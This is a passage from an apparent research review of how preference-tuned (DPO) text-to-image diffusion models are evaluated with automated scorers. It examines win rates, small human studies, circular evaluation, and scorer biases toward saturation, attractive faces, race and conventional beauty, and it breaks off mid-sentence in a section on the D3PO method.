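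Wu and colleagues break down HPS v2's accuracy by the two models that made the images. HPS v2 picks the human favourite 98.8% of the time when one image comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker model. Its accuracy falls to 72.0% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and to 67.5% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. People also find these closer pairs hard, with annotators agreeing on 65.2% and 62.1% of them, compared with 93.1% of the GLIDE pairs. A DPO experiment usually compares a model with a tuned copy of itself, and scorer-labelled DPO often compares two images from the same model. Both kinds of pair are likely to be close, so HPS v2 is probably less accurate on them than its overall 83.3%.

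## Why results are judged by scorers rather than people, and what a win rate shows

Most published results in this field depend on scorers alone, even though scorers are least accurate on the close pairs that DPO experiments tend to produce.

### The usual protocol

The test prompts nearly always come from three sets: 500 from the test split of Pick-a-Pic v2, 400 from the HPS v2 benchmark (usually called HPDv2), and 1,632 from PartiPrompts, which was released with Google's Parti generator. The tuned and untuned models each make an image for every prompt, starting from the same random noise, which removes one source of chance differences between their images. Kang and colleagues use five random seeds per prompt on the first two sets and one on PartiPrompts, so each model makes about 6,100 images.

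The usual five scorers then rate the images, and *Linear-DPO* adds HPSv3. Papers report either mean scores or a scorer win rate, the share of the tuned model's images that the scorer rates above the untuned model's image for the same prompt and seed. Some papers use a different procedure. For example, *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to generators that need only a few denoising steps, takes 500 prompts from each set, uses four seeds, and reports only PickScore and the aesthetic score.

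### Cost, speed and repeatability

Kang and colleagues' main table compares nine tuned versions of SD 1.5 with the original, using about 55,000 pairs of images. At ten seconds a pair, one human vote on each would take about 150 hours, and the smaller experiments would add to that. Scorers also make it practical to follow a model through training. In *ToPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted the scores from three scorers at successive checkpoints of a 500-update run. (ToPO is a version of Diffusion-DPO that gives more weight to the regions and denoising steps at which the winner and loser differ.) A scorer gives the same image the same number every time, so anyone with the images can check a result. PickScore also did well at judging whole models in its developers' tests.

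Scores can be hard to compare across papers. The table gives PickScore, multiplied by 100, for untuned SDXL and for SDXL after Diffusion-DPO, both on Pick-a-Pic prompts. One row comes from *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced DMPO.

| Paper | Untuned SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 22.27 | 22.72 | 0.45 |
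| Li and colleagues | 22.29 | 22.71 | 0.42 |
| *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* | 22.03 | 22.56 | 0.53 |
| Xu and colleagues | 21.87 | 22.26 | 0.40 |

The tuned model in Xu and colleagues' evaluation scores no higher than the untuned model in Kang and colleagues'. Differences in sampler, image size or software could each cause this. The gain from tuning varies much less between papers than the scores do, at least for PickScore. For HPS v2, with scores also multiplied by 100, the gain ranges from 0.5 to 1.4.

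Copying a score from one paper into another's table can be misleading because the evaluation settings may differ. Li and colleagues copied DMPO's scores on SD 1.5 because neither its code nor its weights were available. Their table lists an HPS v2 score of 27.05 for DMPO, a full point below Linear-DPO. But the DMPO paper reports 26.61 for untuned SDXL, while Li and colleagues measured 28.05 for the same model, so much of DMPO's apparent deficit may come from the evaluation settings.

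### Human studies are few and small

Human studies of DPO variants, where they exist at all, tend to cover a handful of comparisons with a few hundred pairs at most.

Xu and colleagues showed 16 people pairs of SDXL images for 300 prompts, with the method names hidden and ties allowed. ToPO won 66.0% of comparisons with untuned SDXL and 63.3% of those with Diffusion-DPO. On visual appeal alone, it beat Diffusion-DPO 70.7% of the time. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, however, ToPO's mean PickScore is almost the same as Diffusion-DPO's (22.270 against 22.264), and its aesthetic score is very slightly lower. Its HPS v2 and ImageReward scores are higher. Xu and colleagues were testing their own method, and the human study may have used different prompts, but two of the five scorers seem to have failed to detect a difference that people saw fairly easily.

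*Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025), which introduced Diffusion-DRO, used evaluators from Amazon Mechanical Turk and took a majority vote on each prompt. From each method's output, the researchers chose the image with the median PickScore. This guards against picking flattering examples, but it also means the evaluators never saw the images with the highest PickScores, where the scorer's mistakes might have been most visible.

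Small studies can confirm only large improvements. Ma and colleagues used 100 pairs when they asked people to compare images selected with HPSv3 and with older scorers. That was enough to confirm a preference for HPSv3 over ImageReward, where the win rate was 87%, but an observed win rate of 60% on 100 pairs has a margin of error of about ten points. A study would need nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55% to 45%. Many reported differences between DPO variants are probably no larger than that preference.

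### A win rate has no units

A scorer win rate measures how often the tuned model's image scores higher, but not by how much. A model that raised every image's PickScore by 0.001 would have a win rate of 100%.

Suppose the difference between the two scores varies from prompt to prompt along a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi(m/s)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving every difference halves both $m$ and $s$ and leaves the win rate unchanged. It measures how consistent the improvement is, relative to its own variation.

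Kang and colleagues report both win rates and mean scores for SD 1.5, and the two measures rank Diffusion-DPO and SFT differently. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-DPO has the higher PickScore win rate against the untuned model, 80.4% to SFT's 80.0%, but SFT has the higher mean PickScore, 21.42 to 21.36. The same reversal occurs on the other two prompt sets. The gaps are small, but the pattern suggests that SFT wins slightly less often and by slightly larger margins.

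Diffusion-DPO's 80.4% win rate corresponds to an average chance of only about 65%, according to PickScore, that a user would pick the tuned image. The win rate is higher because it counts a 51% prediction as a full win. The untuned model's mean is 20.66, so Diffusion-DPO's mean gain is 0.70. With a win rate of 80.4%, the formula gives $s \approx 0.82$. Putting differences of that size through PickScore's own preference formula, with its multiplier at about 100, gives the 65% figure.

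A model can win most comparisons without raising the average score. On SDXL with the HPDv2 prompts, MaPO beat the untuned model on ImageReward 61.5% of the time, yet its mean score was 0.84, against 0.85 for the untuned model. Kang and colleagues seem to have used only one seed for MaPO here, so its mean is less certain than the others. Still, many small gains and a few bad failures would produce figures like these.

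Scorers also rarely produce ties, because two images almost never get exactly the same score. In a study of inpainting models described below, volunteers compared two tuned models with their untuned versions and judged 40% of the pairs to be ties for one model and 43% for the other. A scorer would have given one image a higher score in nearly all of those pairs.

### Diffusion-DPO against Diffusion-KTO

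Kang and colleagues evaluated the original released weights for Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO, as well as versions they trained themselves. The table gives percentage win rates against untuned SD 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Model | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 77.8 | 69.3 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 67.1 |
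| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 80.4 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | 80.8 | 85.8 | 59.8 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| Diffusion-KTO, retrained | 75.2 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| SFT | 80.0 | 84.2 | 59.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 90.0 | 83.8 | 64.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 |

Among the retrained models, Diffusion-DPO beats Diffusion-KTO by five points on PickScore and loses to it by eleven on HPS v2. If a paper reported only one of these scorers, the choice of scorer would determine which method appeared better.

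The PickScore result is much weaker than the HPS v2 result. Retraining Diffusion-KTO lowered its PickScore win rate by 5.6 points, although Kang and colleagues trained it for five times as many updates as the original recipe. That drop is larger than the gap between the two methods, and with the released weights Diffusion-KTO leads on PickScore too. Its lead on HPS v2 is over ten points with either set of weights, and retraining changed each model's HPS v2 win rate by less than three points. Sampling error for these win rates is only about one point, so the choice of training run adds more uncertainty than the choice of test images. Researchers rarely measure this variation between runs because they would have to train each model several times.

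The average column can also mislead, because it gives CLIP, which was not trained on preferences, and the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, the same weight as the other scorers. In the bottom row, Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes leads SFT by two points on average, but that lead comes entirely from PickScore and CLIP, and SFT is ahead on the other three scorers. On PartiPrompts the modified method leads on all five, which is better evidence for it than the average.

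### Why plain fine-tuning does so well on SD 1.5

SFT never uses the losing images, yet in the table it averages 76.8%, against 69.4% for retrained Diffusion-DPO. Li and colleagues also found that SFT did better on SD 1.5, with a higher mean than Diffusion-DPO for all six scorers on all three prompt sets. On SDXL the order reverses. On the Pick-a-Pic prompts, SFT lowers PickScore from the untuned model's 22.29 to 21.71, while Diffusion-DPO raises it to 22.71. SFT also scores below the untuned model there on all of the other five scorers except CLIP.

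This result may also arise because the winners in Pick-a-Pic v2 improve on SD 1.5's usual output but not on SDXL's, the explanation suggested earlier for Fu and colleagues' similar results. Li and colleagues tested the effect of image quality on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with three training sets of increasing quality: Pick-a-Pic v2, the full HPSv3 dataset, and its subset of recent images and photographs. SFT lowered the model's HPSv3 score from 12.18 to 11.35, 11.76 and 11.99 respectively, so training on better images did less harm. However, the datasets also differ in size, prompts and annotators, so the test does not isolate the effect of image quality. HPSv3 was also trained on the HPSv3 dataset, so it may favour models trained on the second and third sets.

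Image quality can't be the whole explanation, because papers report different effects of SFT on SDXL. Xu and colleagues also found a fall in PickScore, from 21.87 to 21.48, but *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* reports a slight rise, from 22.03 to 22.24. The amount of training probably matters, since a short or gentle run changes SDXL only a little, while a longer one pulls it towards the training images. SFT also means different things in different papers. Kang and colleagues trained on winners only and note that earlier studies had included the losers, which would make SFT easier to beat.

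On SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO may also lose to SFT because it changes the model only subtly. The benefits of the two methods seem to add up at least partly. On the HPDv2 prompts, Diffusion-DRO's PickScore win rate was 79.8% against the released Diffusion-DPO model, but only 63.6% when Diffusion-DPO started from an SFT model.

On SD 1.5, ToPO's PickScore of 21.54 is 0.60 above Diffusion-DPO's, but ToPO started from an SFT model that already scored 21.18, so about 0.23 of the gap existed before ToPO training began. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues gave both methods the same starting point, data order and number of updates, and ToPO still did better. Without a control like that, or at least an SFT baseline, a gain on SD 1.5 may show only that the dataset contains better pictures than the model makes.

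### The circularity argument

Suppose that a model tuned on Pick-a-Pic v2 gets a higher PickScore than before. One can argue that this says little about what people in general prefer:

1. Pick-a-Pic v2 records the choices of people who used one web app, among images from a small number of generators.
2. PickScore learned from an earlier release of the same collection, so it predicts what those users would choose.
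3. Diffusion-DPO fits the generator to the same users' choices.
4. Some of those choices reflect the users' own taste, or the particular generators they were comparing, and other people would not share them.
5. Training on the choices can therefore raise PickScore even if it teaches the model only what is peculiar to those users.

Only the fourth premise needs evidence, and there is some. Scorers do especially well at predicting the choices of their own annotators, as PickScore does on Pick-a-Pic. When Li and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with Linear-DPO on part of HPSv3's dataset, HPSv3 gave the largest win rate over the untuned model, at 78.4%, compared with 62.2% from HPS v2 and 60.3% from PickScore. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, where Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic, PickScore gave the largest win rate. HPSv3 may simply be more sensitive to small improvements,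 but in both cases the highest win rate came from the scorer that shared the tuned model's training data.

The circularity is milder than in training against a scorer. Offline human-labelled DPO never uses PickScore's output during training, so the generator can't be trained directly to exploit the scorer's mistakes. This can still happen indirectly when researchers choose settings by PickScore, as Li and colleagues did for $\beta$. The circularity affects SFT and Diffusion-KTO as much as Diffusion-DPO when all three train on Pick-a-Pic, so it makes their gains over the untuned model more doubtful than the differences between them.

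The test prompts are not in the training set, and two of the three prompt sets come from other sources. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, Diffusion-DPO's PickScore win rate is 71.5% on PartiPrompts and 82.1% on the HPDv2 prompts, so the model has not just memorised how to handle certain prompts. This supports the protocol but doesn't address the fourth premise, because PickScore still reflects the same users' taste.

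Scorers trained on other people's choices are a better test of whether Diffusion-DPO learned more than the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users. Retrained Diffusion-DPO beats SD 1.5 on 72.0% of images by HPS v2 and 69.2% by ImageReward, and neither scorer was trained on Pick-a-Pic. HPSv3 was partly trained on it, so its agreement counts for less. Unless these scorers are all wrong in the same way, at least part of what the model learned appeals to people outside the Pick-a-Pic app.

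### Scorers that agree and may all be wrong

Fu and colleagues rely on agreement between scorers to conclude that their method aligns the model better without a loss of quality. With their safeguard, the PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward scores rose, while the aesthetic score held steady or improved. Their conclusion follows only if at least one of these scores falls when image quality does.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, found a case where that may not have happened. They studied inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked part of a picture according to a prompt. For each masked picture, they generated 16 candidates, used a scorer to pick the best and worst as winner and loser, and trained with DPO on these pairs. They did this with each of nine scorers, with an ensemble that averaged the scorers' rankings, and with randomly chosen pairs as a control.

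The same nine scorers and GPT-4, a general OpenAI model that accepts images, judged the results. GPT-4 gave each picture up to 40 points for aesthetic quality, 30 for structure and 30 for fit to the prompt. The table gives some results for BrushNet, a diffusion model, on the BrushBench test set.

| Source of the training labels | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | PickScore | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 27.51 | 5.75 | 22.13 | 79.4 |
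| Random choice | 27.50 | 5.74 | 22.13 | 79.2 |
| HPS v2 | 27.82 | 5.98 | 22.14 | 79.9 |
| PickScore | 27.32 | 5.75 | 22.25 | 82.7 |
| Ensemble | 27.80 | 6.07 | 22.23 | 82.2 |

Training on random labels changed almost nothing, so the gains come from the labels rather than from further training. HPS v2 and HPSv3 both scored the model trained on HPS v2's labels above the one trained on PickScore's, and HPS v2 scored the PickScore-trained model below the untuned one. GPT-4 ranked the PickScore-trained model above the HPS v2-trained one by a clear margin. On FLUX.1 Fill, a flow-matching model, HPS v2's labels gave the best results according to both GPT-4 and the scorers.

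The disagreement grew sharper with more training data. Shen and colleagues used HPS v2 to choose the pairs, and increased both the number of candidates per picture and the number of training examples. Scores from the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore all rose, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. The researchers suspect that the scorers share biases, and their sample images from BrushNet had become too bright, too detailed and unnaturally vivid.

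In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such biases in the scorers' training data. They had GPT-4 rate the images in 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets. In HPS v2's data, winners scored 4.1 points higher than losers on colour and 3.6 points higher on composition. In Pick-a-Pic, both gaps were close to zero. HPS v2 and PickScore therefore seem to be biased somewhat differently, which should make their agreement more informative than agreement between HPS v2 and HPSv3, whose training data have more in common. But PickScore's scores also rose in the experiments where GPT-4's ratings fell, so agreement between HPS v2 and PickScore doesn't guarantee that the images are better either.

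Averaging the scorers does not fully solve the problem, because an average can cancel opposing biases but keeps any that the scorers share. Yuan and colleagues compared their ensemble with CaPO, an earlier method that puts several scorers' outputs on a common scale before training. On FLUX.1 Fill, the ensemble scored higher than CaPO on most of the public scorers, but GPT-4 rated CaPO higher, by 88.5 to 87.6.

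How much weight these results deserve depends on how reliably GPT-4 judges images. When volunteers compared 500 pairs of inpainted images, GPT-4 agreed with them 86% of the time, HPS v2 82%, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor 80% each, and ImageReward 77%. GPT-4's advantage is modest, and like the scorers, it could have its own biases. Yuan and colleagues later added another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, as a judge, and it also rated the ensemble-trained models above the untuned ones.

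People preferred those models too. In a blind comparison by 30 volunteers, with 100 pairs for each match-up, the tuned FLUX.1 Fill won 45% of the time and lost 15%, and the tuned BrushNet won 40% and lost 17%. But the tuned models they judged were all trained on the ensemble's labels. The evidence that HPS v2's labels eventually made images worse, while scores from four scorers rose, consists of GPT-4's ratings and the sample images the researchers inspected.

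## Image properties that raise scores without raising quality

The over-bright pictures from BrushNet suggest that scorers reward some features for their own sake. A scorer is biased towards a feature, such as strong colour, if adding it raises the score by more than it raises people's considered judgement of the image. To test for this, researchers change the feature alone, turning an image $x$ into $x'$, and watch the score. A full test compares the scorer with people:

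$$\text{bias} = \sigma\big(s(c,x')-s(c,x)\big) - P_{\text{people}}(x'\succ x\mid c)$$

The first term is the scorer's predicted chance that a person would choose the changed image, and the second is the share of people who do choose it. If a scorer predicts 75% and people split evenly, the bias is 25 points. (A scorer can also err by ignoring something people care about, such as a malformed hand.)

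Most studies show that a scorer is sensitive to a feature but don't measure how far people would agree with the scorer.

### Guidance and saturation

The guidance scale is the best-documented case. *Guidance Matters* used SDXL to generate an astronaut riding a horse at four guidance scales. The HPS v2 score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the images got visibly worse. If HPS v2's multiplier is about 100, it predicts that about three in four people would choose the last image over the first.

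On 100 Pick-a-Pic prompts, HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP also gave higher scores at larger guidance scales, while PickScore and the aesthetic predictor did not. The paper is inconsistent about PickScore, which it later lists among the scorers that large scales strongly affect. Its averages may explain the inconsistency. With plain guidance, the mean PickScore is 22.50 at a scale of 5.5, 22.64 at 8.9 and 22.40 at 13.5, so PickScore seems to rise with a moderate increase in scale and fall with a larger one. However, another entry gives 22.61 at a scale of about 15.

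Raising the guidance scale also affects how well an image matches its prompt. SDXL's score on GenEval, which checks for requested objects, rose from 55.8% at a scale of 5.5 to 58.1% at 8.8, so some of the increase in the learned scorers' ratings may reflect better prompt matching.

To isolate the effect of colour, the researchers altered the saturation of 20 real photographs from COCO. HPS v2 scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the photographs, and so did ImageReward scores. The objects in each photograph stayed the same, so a better fit to the prompt is unlikely to explain the result. But no one rated the altered photographs, and slightly more saturation may have improved some of them.

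### Guidance-aware evaluation

This sensitivity matters for anyone who proposes a new way of sampling from a diffusion model. A method that strengthens guidance as a side effect will get higher scores, even if turning up the ordinary guidance scale would have done just as well. *Guidance Matters* measures this side effect. At each denoising step, let $\Delta\epsilon$ be the prompted prediction minus the unprompted one, and let $\tilde\epsilon^*$ be the prediction that the new method actually uses. It splits into

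$$\tilde\epsilon^* = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega^{e}\,\Delta\epsilon + \epsilon^{\perp}, \qquad \omega^{e} = \frac{(\tilde\epsilon^*-\epsilon_{\text{uncond}})\cdot\Delta\epsilon}{\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2}$$

The last part, $\epsilon^{\perp}$, is orthogonal to $\Delta\epsilon$, so ordinary guidance could not have produced it at that step. The average of $\omega^e$ over all steps is the method's effective guidance scale. Guidance-aware evaluation compares the method with ordinary guidance at both that scale and the usual one.

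The table shows percentage win rates for five methods on SDXL with Pick-a-Pic prompts. The first figure in each pair is the win rate against plain guidance at a scale of 5.5, and the second is the win rate against plain guidance at the method's effective scale.

| Method | Effective scale | HPS v2 | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 13.5 | 90 → 74 | 72 → 73 | 79 → 67 |
| CFG++ | 8.9 | 82 → 68 | 56 → 57 | 55 → 54 |
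| SAG | 8.1 | 75 → 59 | 62 → 56 | 66 → 56 |
| TDG | 8.3 | 62 → 48 | 51 → 51 | 59 → 49 |
| APG | 15.1 | 20 → 20 | 45 → 45 | 44 → 39 |

With 100 prompts, each figure's margin of error is up to ten points, so the smaller changes are weak evidence. HPSv3 seems to share the bias, though perhaps less strongly than HPS v2. Z-Sampling, which alternates denoising with steps back towards noise, keeps a clear lead on all three scorers, so stronger guidance can't explain all of its lead.

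The researchers built TDG (Transcendent Diffusion Guidance) as a decoy to exploit the bias. It blanks out a random half of the prompt's tokens, makes a third noise prediction from the rest, and adds the difference between the full and weakened predictions to the usual guidance. With the published settings, the multiplier on $\Delta\epsilon$ is $5.5\times1.8\times2.6/3.6\approx7.2$ before the new term adds anything, so TDG strengthens ordinary guidance. On 3,200 prompts from HPS v2's dataset, HPS v2 scored TDG higher than plain guidance at 5.5 on 67% of prompts, but higher than plain guidance at TDG's effective scale on only 47%. The researchers had chosen TDG's settings by searching for the highest HPS v2 win rate, as someone developing a real method might.

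Sadat, Hilliges and Weber developed APG to allow high guidance without oversaturation, but HPS v2 scores ordinary guidance higher on 80% of prompts, even at a matching scale of about 15, where oversaturation should be at its worst. HPS v2 seems to penalise reducing oversaturation, although the paper also gives APG a slightly higher mean HPS v2 score than plain guidance at 5.5 (28.70 against 28.51), which is hard to reconcile with such a low win rate.

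Guidance-aware evaluation removes any credit a method gets for stronger guidance, even if people would also prefer the more strongly guided images. *Guidance Matters* argues from sample images and FID that quality suffers at high guidance scales, but FID is weak evidence because people often prefer images with a worse FID.

### Where taste ends and bias begins

Kirstain and colleagues found that Pick-a-Pic users, choosing between images from an early version of SDXL, usually preferred fairly strong guidance (a scale of 9) to weaker guidance (a scale of 3). A scorer that learned from such choices should therefore give higher scores as guidance rises over that range.

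The astronaut's score fits this better than its total rise suggests. About two thirds of the increase comes between 5.5 and 10, where users might well agree that the picture improves, and only 0.03 comes between 15 and 20. HPS v2's main fault here seems to be that its score doesn't fall when the picture gets worse. Perhaps people usually preferred the more vivid of two images in its training data, and the data contained too few overdone images to show when more vividness makes a picture worse.

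If a scorer favours bright, busy pictures, that bias could help one generator and harm another. In the inpainting experiments by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 rated pictures from models trained with DPO on scorers' labels. The BrushNet model trained on HPS v2's labels scored 79.2 for brightness, 83.0 for composition and 81.3 for colour, compared with 73.5, 75.0 and 70.6 for the one trained on PickScore's labels. For FLUX.1 Fill, the two versions differed by at most 1.2 points on each measure. BrushNet's pictures are vivid before any tuning and FLUX.1 Fill's are plain, so a push towards brighter, busier pictures made BrushNet's worse and FLUX.1 Fill's better.

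Brightness, colour and detail changed together in these experiments, so the results can't show that HPS v2 rewards clutter by itself. No study seems to have varied only the amount of detail or ornament in an image.

### Attractive faces

A scorer's agreement with people doesn't show that it measures image quality if people's quick choices depend on something other than what they were asked to judge. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Of those two, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image fidelity or quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

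Favouring an attractive face is arguably just taste in that second condition, but it is an error in the first, because a photograph of a plain face is no less faithful. A scorer trained on such choices can predict them accurately and still measure quality poorly.

Mannering and colleagues edited 100 face photographs along 40 attributes, one at a time and by varying amounts, and scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face". The correlation between score and the strength of the "attractive" edit was 0.68 for HPS v2.1 (an update of HPS v2), 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.30 for ImageReward. For the first three scorers, no other attribute had a stronger correlation. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP or the aesthetic predictor, so the bias probably came from training on preferences. ImageReward's instructions to annotators put less weight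 on personal taste, which may explain its weaker correlation.

The edits may change more than attractiveness, because the labels behind them could also reflect youth or make-up. Youth had the second-strongest correlation with PickScore, at 0.56. Editing can also change image quality, so the researchers scored unedited photographs as well. In these photographs, HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in each of two datasets.

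If a prompt asks for an unattractive face, making the face more attractive contradicts the prompt, whatever the viewer's taste. Mannering and colleagues tested the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" with ReNO, which raises a score by adjusting a generator's starting noise without changing its weights. When they used it to raise the HPS v2.1 scores of images from the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, as estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1.

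### Requests for ugly or sad images

In *Position*, a paper on aesthetic alignment, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of conflict more broadly. They rewrote 300 ordinary captions to request features that people usually dislike, such as blur, clashing colours or gloomy lighting. Several generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite, and the scorers rated both images against the rewritten caption. The researchers used a large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with people's, to determine which image fitted the rewritten caption better.

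HPSv3 gave the better-fitting image the higher score only 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The figure was 56.5% for HPS v2.1, 76.2% for ImageReward and 85.1% for PickScore. It was 91.3% for a version of CLIP with no preference training and 96.5% for BLIP, the model ImageReward started from. The scorers' starting models could evidently recognise most of these requests, so preference training seems to have made the scorers favour conventional beauty over fit to the prompt.

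In a narrower experiment, Guo and colleagues generated images of happiness and used an image editor to produce sad, angry and fearful versions, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching image higher 44% of the time for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. HPS v2 did better, at 88%, 64% and 70%. However, every negative image was an edit of a happy one, so a scorer that penalises traces of editing would also appear to penalise sadness.

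### Race and skin tone

Taylor and colleagues found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely to pass the aesthetic predictor's 6.5 threshold than images with captions mentioning men. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the person in the picture from the effects of lighting, style and other differences between the images.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested scorers on sets of synthetic images designed to differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". Scores also followed occupational stereotypes, with images of men tending to score higher in male-dominated jobs and images of women in female-dominated ones.

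The researchers then used ReNO with prompts that did not mention race, starting from noise that produced people of known apparent race. After optimisation for HPS, a classifier labelled 89% of the originally non-White subjects as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Optimising for PickScore sexualised images more often, especially images of women. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also reports more unsafe images after fine-tuning on PickScore than on HPS v2.

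Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their matched images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) changed only the skin in each image, making it lighter or darker by up to 15 units on a standard lightness scale. On 54 faces generated by SDXL, the aesthetic predictor strongly favoured darker skin. Selecting the highest-scoring of four candidates shifted skin tone by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. On 210 real faces that shift disappeared, and both lighter and darker versions scored slightly lower than the originals.

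Xu also ran a placebo test, applying the same lightness change to everything except the skin. For the aesthetic predictor and PickScore, the penalty was about as large as before, so these two scorers seem to penalise any departure from the original photograph, whichever part is changed. This does not refute the findings about race, since apparent race involves much more than skin lightness, but it is a reason to repeat those tests on photographs. An effect found on synthetic faces may come from the way a generator renders them.

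In another of Xu's controls, PickScore scored strongly blurred versions of the real faces higher than the originals. Xu did not ask people to compare them, but it seems unlikely that most would prefer the blurred versions.

### DPO-tuned models have not had this check

*Guidance Matters* evaluates sampling methods, and no published study appears to have applied its check to an image generator tuned with DPO. The check is worth trying there because DPO tuning could have the same effect as raising the guidance scale. The Diffusion-DPO loss trains the prompted prediction, while guidance multiplies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, $\Delta\epsilon$. If tuning shifts the prompted prediction by $\delta$ and leaves the unprompted one unchanged, the guided prediction shifts by $\omega\delta$. If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\Delta\epsilon$, the tuned model at a nominal scale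 of 7.5 behaves like the original at 8.25. Comparing the models at the same nominal scale, as Kang and colleagues did, would not reveal this.

In *Guidance Matters*, raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 8.9 increased the mean HPS v2 score by 0.54 and the mean PickScore by 0.14. Papers on Diffusion-DPO report gains on SDXL of 0.5 to 1.4 for HPS v2 and 0.40 to 0.53 for PickScore. A similar increase in effective guidance could therefore match the smallest HPS v2 gains, but only about a third of the PickScore gains. The prompts and samplers differ, so this is only a rough estimate of the possible effect.

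To run the check, researchers would measure the tuned model's effective scale along the original model's $\Delta\epsilon$, then compare the tuned model with the original run at that scale. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) uses a related idea to control how strongly the preferences affect sampling. It treats the difference between a DPO-tuned model's prediction and the original's as a guidance direction with an adjustable weight.

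Most tests for the other biases have used tuning methods other than direct preference optimisation. Mannering and colleagues found that faces became more attractive under direct reward maximisation, and most of the tuned models that Guo and colleagues tested had been trained with reinforcement learning. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) reports greater gender imbalance in two video generators after tuning with reward models.

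DPO on offline human labels may be less prone to exaggerate colour, at least on Pick-a-Pic, where Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference in colour between winning and losing images. But Fu and colleagues saw oversaturated images when they trained SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for longer than usual, so a tuned model may have a colour bias even if its training labels don't.

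## Training on preference labels produced by a scorer

When a scorer chooses the winning images for training, the generator can pick up the scorer's biases. Researchers take that risk because human labels are slow to collect and soon out of date. The images in Pick-a-Pic v2, for example, come from generators weaker than Stable Diffusion 3. Once training changes a generator, it also starts to make images that nobody has compared.

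People can label the new images too, but it takes a lot of work. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) used 16 people to compare two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten training rounds. That is 40,000 comparisons, or 2,500 per person.

### The labelling loop

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, describe a loop that replaces those people with a scorer. In outline:

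1. Generate several images for each prompt with the current model.
2. Rank them with the scorer.
3. Pair a higher-ranked image with a lower-ranked one, often the best with the worst.
4. Update the model on these pairs with a DPO loss.
5. Return to the first step with the updated model.

Shekhar and colleagues add each round's images to the existing data, while other versions train only on the newest pairs.

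Generating more images per prompt and pairing the best with the worst makes the labels less sensitive to random error in the scorer. If scores follow a bell curve, two random images differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of eight differ by 2.8. Random error is less likely to reverse the wider gap. More images don't correct a consistent bias, however. If a scorer overrates saturation, the image it ranks best of eight will tend to be one of the most saturated.

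The loop also gives the model feedback that a fixed dataset cannot. If the model starts to make bad images unlike any in the training pairs, those images appear among the next round's candidates, and the scorer can mark them as losers if it detects their flaws.

### D3PO and credit for every step

D3PO, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced, trains on the denoising steps that actually produced each image, whereas Diffusion-DPO adds fresh noise to finished images. Training on a whole path of 20 to 50 steps at once would take over 100 GB of memory by their estimate. D3PO therefore treats denoising as a sequence of decisions and trains on them one at a time. At each step the model starts from the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image, and its decision is the slightly cleaner image that comes next. In place of the reward for a finished image, the theory uses $Q$, the total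 reward expected to follow from a decision. The loss for one step is

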